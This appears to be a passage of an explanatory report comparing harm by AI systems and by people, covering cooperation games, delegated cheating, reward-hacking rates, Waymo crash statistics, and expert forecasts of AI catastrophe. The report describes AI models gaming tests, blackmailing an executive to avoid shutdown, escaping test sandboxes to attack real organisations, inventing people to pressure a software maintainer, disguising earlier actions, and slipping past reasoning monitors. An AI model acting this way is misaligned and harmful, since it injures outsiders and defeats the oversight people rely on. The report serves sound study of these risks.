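Models trained to reason before they answer may follow incentives more closely. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers and found that the reasoning models cooperated less. In mixed groups, OpenAI's o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups earned less as the share of reasoning models rose. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the same kind of free-riding in public goods games.

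Reasoning doesn't reduce cooperation when cooperation is also the selfish choice. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating was each player's best move whatever the other did. Reasoning models almost always cooperated, while non-reasoning models often failed to. In Affonso's tests, reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 28.5% without reasoning to 26.5% with it.

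### Cheating through a machine

The closest comparison of people and models on the same task concerns honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls shown on a screen. People earned 1 cent for each point they reported, which came to 35 cents for honest reports and 60 cents for ten sixes.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others handed the task to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

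| How the rolls were reported | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program, using the participant's exact rules | about 75% |
| By a program, trained on an example the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a program, with a goal the participant set on a dial | about 15% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. The 15% may exaggerate the effect, because any setting below full accuracy counted as dishonest, and some participants may have seen the dial as a choice between two legitimate aims. But a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

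In the next experiment, which used language models, 390 people each wrote instructions for a human agent and a machine agent. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than people. Many of the 975 people who served as agents refused to cheat, even though they earned more for following instructions. By contrast, when the instructions called for reporting only sixes, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

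Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of what they declared, so cheating took money from a charity. This time, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents, with average requests to declare 83% and 85% of income respectively. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

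In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually became honest after any warning, even a general reminder about fairness. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. Developers cannot write such a ban for every kind of dishonesty.

Machines could also increase cheating by making delegation cheaper. If people delegate 1,000 tasks to human agents, ask for full cheating in 100, and the agents comply 40% of the time, the result is 40 dishonest acts. If machines lead people to delegate 3,000 tasks and the share of dishonest requests stays the same, 95% compliance with those 300 requests produces 285. If the harm counts against the user, people are responsible for all 285, even though no individual has become less honest. Customers may make this worse, because people in another experiment by Köbis and colleagues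 preferred dishonest agents to honest ones.

These models were more obedient than people in two dishonest tasks, but that doesn't mean people reliably refuse to do harm. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of the highest strength. The models in Köbis's experiments are several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often.

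### Cheating without instructions

Models also cheat without being asked. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker comparing how often AI agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range is so wide that a claim about how often "AI" cheats means little unless it names the model.

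Even a low rate of cheating per opportunity can make cheating likely over many opportunities. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, therefore wants the rate to be very close to zero.

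Cheating rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the five models involved were asked afterwards about their behaviour, they called it wrong less than half the time.

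No one appears to have tested people on Gray Swan's scenarios, so the tracker can only compare models with one another. The 5% of people who misreported their own die rolls can't serve as a human baseline, because that figure counts people who cheated at least once in ten rolls, while the tracker counts individual runs. Many people would also fail to spot a loophole in a computer system, which would make them look more honest than they are. A fair test would need workers skilled enough to find the same loopholes, and it would have to give them the same instructions and chance of being caught as the models.

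Gray Swan argues that models learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check, and that cheating on small tasks points to worse behaviour when more is at stake. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* supports the second claim. After researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating did serious harm. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the habit might spread less between tasks that differ more.

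### Blackmail, and the missing human comparison

Researchers also test whether a model will harm someone to protect its goal or avoid replacement. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where each learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and models from four other developers did so in roughly 80% to 96%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves.

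There appears to be no human baseline for this test. Researchers could ask people to play an employee who is about to lose a job and discovers the same secret, but most people would say what they would like to believe about themselves. An experiment that made the threat seem real would be hard to justify ethically. Court records show that some people commit blackmail, but not how many had the chance and didn't take it. A 96% rate is alarming whatever people would do, but without a human rate nobody can calculate how much worse the models are.

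The difference may be smaller than it looks if models learned blackmail from human writing, as Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. That writing is full of bargains in which one side has much more power, such as unequal treaties, take-it-or-leave-it contracts and trade deals made under threat of tariffs. Sornette and colleagues see blackmail as an extreme case of the same pattern. Training a model to be polite makes it less likely to use such tactics but does not remove them, and they may return when the model is under pressure.

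This account plausibly explains where models learned the tactics, but not how often they use them. Models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, yet their cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Later training must therefore matter a great deal, so there is more reason for hope than Sornette and colleagues suggest. But a model no more ready to blackmail than a person could still do far more harm, because it could run in thousands of copies at once.

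### Stakes, test recognition and memory

Models have nothing to gain or lose in these experiments. A person who lies about a die roll earns real money and may feel guilty, while a model earns only a number in the text. But the human stakes are also tiny, since no one could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the rolls. As with war games, a model has little more to lose in real use than in a test. Köbis and colleagues regard the lack of moral qualms as one reason machines obey, so they treat it as part of the result.

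Higher stakes could change the comparison, because people might cheat more for a large profit or less if they could go to prison. Affonso notes that nobody has yet tested whether the models' tendencies persist in ordinary conversation with real money involved.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the difference, since a model already inclined to blackmail might also be more likely to call the situation real. Still, the result counts against the idea that models blackmail only because they recognise the scenario as fictional.

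If models behave better when they recognise a test, tests will understate cheating in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in 80% of test runs. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, but the rate in real work that raised no suspicion would be 10%. People also behave better when they know someone is watching, so human results have the same weakness, though probably not to the same degree.

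The models' training data also includes writing about these games, so they might repeat published results instead of responding to the situation. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memorized results were of little use because their matches ended at random and involved unfamiliar opponents, and that both features came up in the models' written reasons. But defecting when a match is likely to be short is a textbook strategy, so the models could have learned that from their training data too.

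Bin Tareaf tested memory more directly by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected the proposed split received 40 points instead of nothing. The right response was to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its cutoff correctly, and it was also the only one trained to reason. Another accepted 33 and 37 points but rejected 30 or less, much as people do under the normal rules. A third accepted 10 points every time, when it could have had 40 by refusing.

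Trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's choices as much as the payoffs do. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two options in the opposite order, one model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to think step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. Affonso reduced the effect of option order by shuffling the options and their labels, but used only one basic style of prompt on a large scale. Most of Bin Tareaf's models were small, non-reasoning ones, so stronger models may be more consistent. Until researchers have tested whether they are, a cooperation rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model would treat people outside a textbook game.

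## Harm from AI systems in real use

Driving offers the best-measured comparison between AI and people doing the same dangerous work. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

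| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

These figures include every crash involving a taxi, whoever caused it. Nearly half of the reduction came at intersections, where the taxis had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%.

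### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a human crash rate from the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis mostly use, which excludes freeways. It then divides the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles those vehicles drove. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a taxi that hits somebody else's car.

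Waymo raises the human injury rate because the American road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

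The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore reviewed each driverless crash and kept only the 22% it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than people, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

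The two comparisons agree on injuries, which is reassuring, but they differ more by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, because the figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash. But San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 73%.

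The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less damage. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the taxis use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The distance driven is too short for a good comparison of deaths alone. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

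None of these objections is large enough to reverse the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them on city streets without snow. Cheap taxis could still increase the total number of injury crashes by leading people to travel more, but only if the taxis drove more than about 5.6 times as many miles as they replaced.

The benchmark gives no evidence about freeways, where Waymo had trouble in November 2026. Several of its cars drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt, so these events would not appear in an injury count, but they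 show that a good record on one kind of road is weak evidence about another.

Carscoops reported in the same month that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. Many self-driving cars can have the same fault, but a company that finds it can often correct it in every car. This is an advantage over human drivers, because a problem such as drunk driving can't be corrected in everyone at once.

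### AI agents on real outside systems

Nothing like Waymo's record exists for AI agents, the language models that carry out long tasks on computers. The best-documented cases of harm come from security tests in the first nine months of 2026. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public to measure what the model can do.

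In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, involving one more run, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

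The harm was real but limited. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. Mythos 5 then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed anything.

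The third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers later reran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in its test so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

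The incidents Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were milder. Models had submitted real forms, reached paid data without paying and exploited a flaw in a university's server, mostly because they worked around an obstacle when they should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described the real-world impact as minimal, while the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

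### What the developers concluded

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because it had wrongly told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and blamed two faults in the models: they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

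The new explanation is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing the information it had received. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

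AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

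They then placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may be less encouraging than they look, because those models were much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved better with real tool responses, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the ones it received were fabricated. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

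Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. This is important evidence that these models were not seeking power. Anthropic's findings don't fully apply to AISI's case, in which one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and left public messages offering to work with other agents. AISI still attributes this conduct to persistence with the task.

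### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Twenty or so bad runs in a year can't be meaningfully compared with the number of people who commit fraud or break into computers unless the number of tasks is also known. If agents did harm 10 times, their rate would be 1% over 1,000 tasks but one in a million over 10 million tasks. People who did harm in one task out of 10,000 would be far safer than agents with the first rate and far more dangerous than agents with the second.

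Even where researchers know how many runs they examined, the choice of runs can change the rate enormously.

| Runs examined | Runs with unauthorised action on real systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wider search, all transcripts | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's July search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

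Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the last of these figures. The lowest rate is low mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to carry out such an attack. Anthropic's first automated pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and few of those would have been security tests with a real target within reach. The highest rate comes from a very hard task run with open internet access and no safeguards. A useful rate would include only cases where a model could have harmed an outsider and had some reason to, and nobody has published that rate for ordinary use.

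To calculate a comparable human rate, researchers would need to know how many skilled security testers had found themselves connected to strangers' computers during an exercise, and how many had gone on to attack those computers. Professional testers usually agree in writing on which systems they may touch, but Anthropic's instructions to its models contained no such list, so part of the difference between the two groups would come from their instructions.

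AI misconduct should also be easier to detect than human misconduct, because a company can keep a full transcript of an agent's work, and such a record almost never exists for a person. Yet Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and the company discovered the police tip more than two months late.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring of everyday use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but a model that gives a billion responses could still try to get around restrictions up to 100,000 times. The rates also exclude anything the monitor failed to recognise, and they can't be compared directly with human rates because a single response has no human equivalent.

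### What a clean record can prove

A model that has never caused a certain kind of harm may still have a small chance of causing it. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high that chance could plausibly be. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

If the probability of harm in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher value would make a record without harm even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit in the rule is about 3/n.

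- After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.
- After 1 million clean trials, it is 3/1,000,000, or 0.0003%.

If people then used the model a billion times, the first limit would allow 3 million harmful events and the second 3,000. These figures show how much harm is still possible after a clean record, but they aren't predictions, since the true rate could be far lower.

Waymo's taxis, for example, had no crashes with serious injuries over 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles or 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. The upper limit for Los Angeles is 3/67.1, or about 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the rate of 0.15 for human drivers. For Atlanta it is 3/8.6, or about 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. These results are good evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but they are inconclusive for Atlanta.

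Small tests of agents give much wider limits. The five other models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if all 44 runs were treated as coming from a single model, the upper limit on its rate of unsanctioned actions would be about 7%.

### When copies fail together

The rule of three requires independent trials, and copies of one model are not independent. Suppose that 1,000 copies each do one task a day for 1,000 days without causing harm. If the tasks were independent, they would count as a million trials, and the upper limit on the rate of harm would be three in a million. But if the only serious danger is a flaw that would affect every copy on the same day, such as a faulty update, there have been only 1,000 trials. The upper limit is then 0.3% per day, or about one day a year on which all 1,000 copies fail.

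A low average loss can also come with a small chance of a very large one. If 10,000 human bookkeepers each have a 1% chance per year of making a $10,000 mistake, and their mistakes are independent, they lose about $1 million a year, and the total is rarely far from that. If they are replaced by 10,000 copies of a model that has a 0.1% chance per year of making the same mistake in every copy, the average loss falls to $100,000 a year, but a year with the mistake costs $100 million.

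| | Expected cost per year | Cost in a typical year | Cost in the worst case that is at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | $1 million | about $1 million | about $1.3 million |
| 10,000 copies of one model | $100,000 | nothing | $100 million |

The model costs a tenth as much on average, and an auditor who watched it for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes. But those ordinary years would give almost no information about a year with a rare, huge loss. A firm that could easily pay $1 million every year might go bankrupt in such a year. If a large loss did more harm than the same sum spread over many years, the model could be the worse choice despite its lower average cost.

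Copies of the same model don't always behave alike. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI, and language models often give different answers to the same question. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The nine runs with unsanctioned actions therefore provide less evidence about how often the model misbehaves than nine independent runs would.

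Safeguards can also fail together. If an agent's own restraint fails in 10% of dangerous situations and a separate monitor misses 10% of the resulting attacks, harm occurs in 1% of situations, provided the two failures are unrelated. If the monitor fails in the same situations as the restraint, the figure is 10%. Anthropic found this kind of shared failure when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning that justified the attack also led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, so using different kinds of check helps.

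Human errors are usually more varied. People who check one another's work have different training and blind spots, and some refuse to go along with a bad decision, as the maintainer did. Using models from several developers could restore some of this variety. The range from 0% to 60% in AISI's exercises suggests that such models differ, though not completely, since models from both developers attempted attacks.

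People fail together too, most destructively in war, when governments give millions of them the same orders and the same reasons to obey. They can also fail together without orders, as in a bank run. Each depositor who sees others withdrawing money has a good reason to do the same, and together they can ruin a bank that was sound the day before. A fair comparison has to correct the human record for this as well. For example, the 81 years since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war count as about 81 trials, not one for each of the billions of people who lived through them, so they rule out only a high yearly risk.

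## What experts and forecasters say when asked

To estimate how likely AI is to kill hundreds of millions of people, researchers have mostly asked people for a probability, because neither Waymo's record nor a count of misbehaving agents can show it. The answers range from about 0.1% to 95%, partly because the researchers asked different people about different events.

### How researchers get a probability from people

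To estimate a probability, forecasters need a defined event and a deadline. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked participants how likely it was that, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

How a survey defines catastrophe can affect its estimate more than which experts it asks. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The MIT study counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy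 as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The institute's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

People's estimates also depend on the format they answer in. In one of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Among people who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

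Researchers can pay forecasters for accuracy to encourage careful and honest answers. A common rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, for saying 30%, but 0.3 for saying zero. The incentive to be honest is much weaker for rare events. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but says 0.1% increases their expected penalty by less than 1%, so the rule gives forecasters almost no reason to distinguish between two probabilities that differ tenfold.

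Forecasters can't collect a prize after human extinction, and few would wait until 2100 for one. For its later deadlines, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the others will say and earn more for getting close. Those who predicted the others best tended to give lower estimates of risk. They may be better forecasters in general, but superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another, and many already knew one another's views.

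Researchers usually combine the answers by reporting the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, the median is 2% but the mean is about 19%. The median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result. But someone who thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, especially to calculate expected deaths.

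### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2023

The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, and could win prizes for good written reasons. These were the median answers:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
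| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Hadshar, who summarised the arguments with the institute, reports that doubters stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and people would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI might need to succeed only once, and could use biological weapons, nuclear weapons or a technology nobody has thought of.

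Different expectations about AI's progress explained only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference between the groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to work through their reasons. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

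In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, but naming a specific cause probably made it easier to imagine.

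### The expert panel in 2026

The best current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Since 2025, the institute has used it to repeatedly survey AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the same definition as the tournament.

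They also gave separate answers for different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with those from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which assume no particular speed.

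| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 and about 12 times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a huge one.

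The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, defined as an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% (0.62 × 0.5) of one by then. The most commonly expected causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

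Asking forecasters whether AI will cause an event with 50 deaths by 2050 can be worthwhile only because AI has so far done little harm of that kind. Nobody would ask the same question about people, since armed groups cause such events many times a year.

### People who work on AI safety

AI safety leaders give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people working on threats to humanity's future, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would become extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

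This question covers much more than the panel's, because people could lose power permanently without anyone dying. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment significantly more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Respondents who expected the same future could therefore give very different numbers.

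The group is also unrepresentative, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas. Specialists in any danger may be unusually worried because of what they know or because worry led them to specialise, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

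Of the same 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while opinion on preventing takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less effort. This doesn't mean that they considered human takeover more likely or worse, because a person could think AI takeover the greater danger and still want additional effort to go to the problem that fewer people are working on.

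### AI and other dangers on the same scale

A fair comparison needs the same people to judge AI and other causes by the same definition. The tournament's superforecasters did this for 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

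The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. If we treat their median estimates as one person's beliefs, that person would expect about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, three times the superforecasters' figure for a nuclear catastrophe, but that comparison mixes estimates from two different groups.

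In a separate 2024 survey by the institute, the median nuclear specialist gave about a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave about 1%. These figures can't be compared directly with the AI forecasts, which concern the death of 10% of humanity, or about 80 times as many people. The superforecasters' 1% is also hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance to a far deadlier nuclear catastrophe by 2050. The less deadly event should normally get the higher probability, although the groups and deadlines were different.

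The 2026 panel estimated the risk from AI and from all causes together, but gave no separate figure for nuclear risk. The institute has also started asking four leading AI models for the same forecasts and reporting their median answer. One reason it gives is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
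|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.05% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid progress | 10% | 15% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 12.3% | 19% |

The AI models gave higher probabilities than the experts, but they may have learned from published human forecasts, so their answers can't be treated as independent evidence. Their forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

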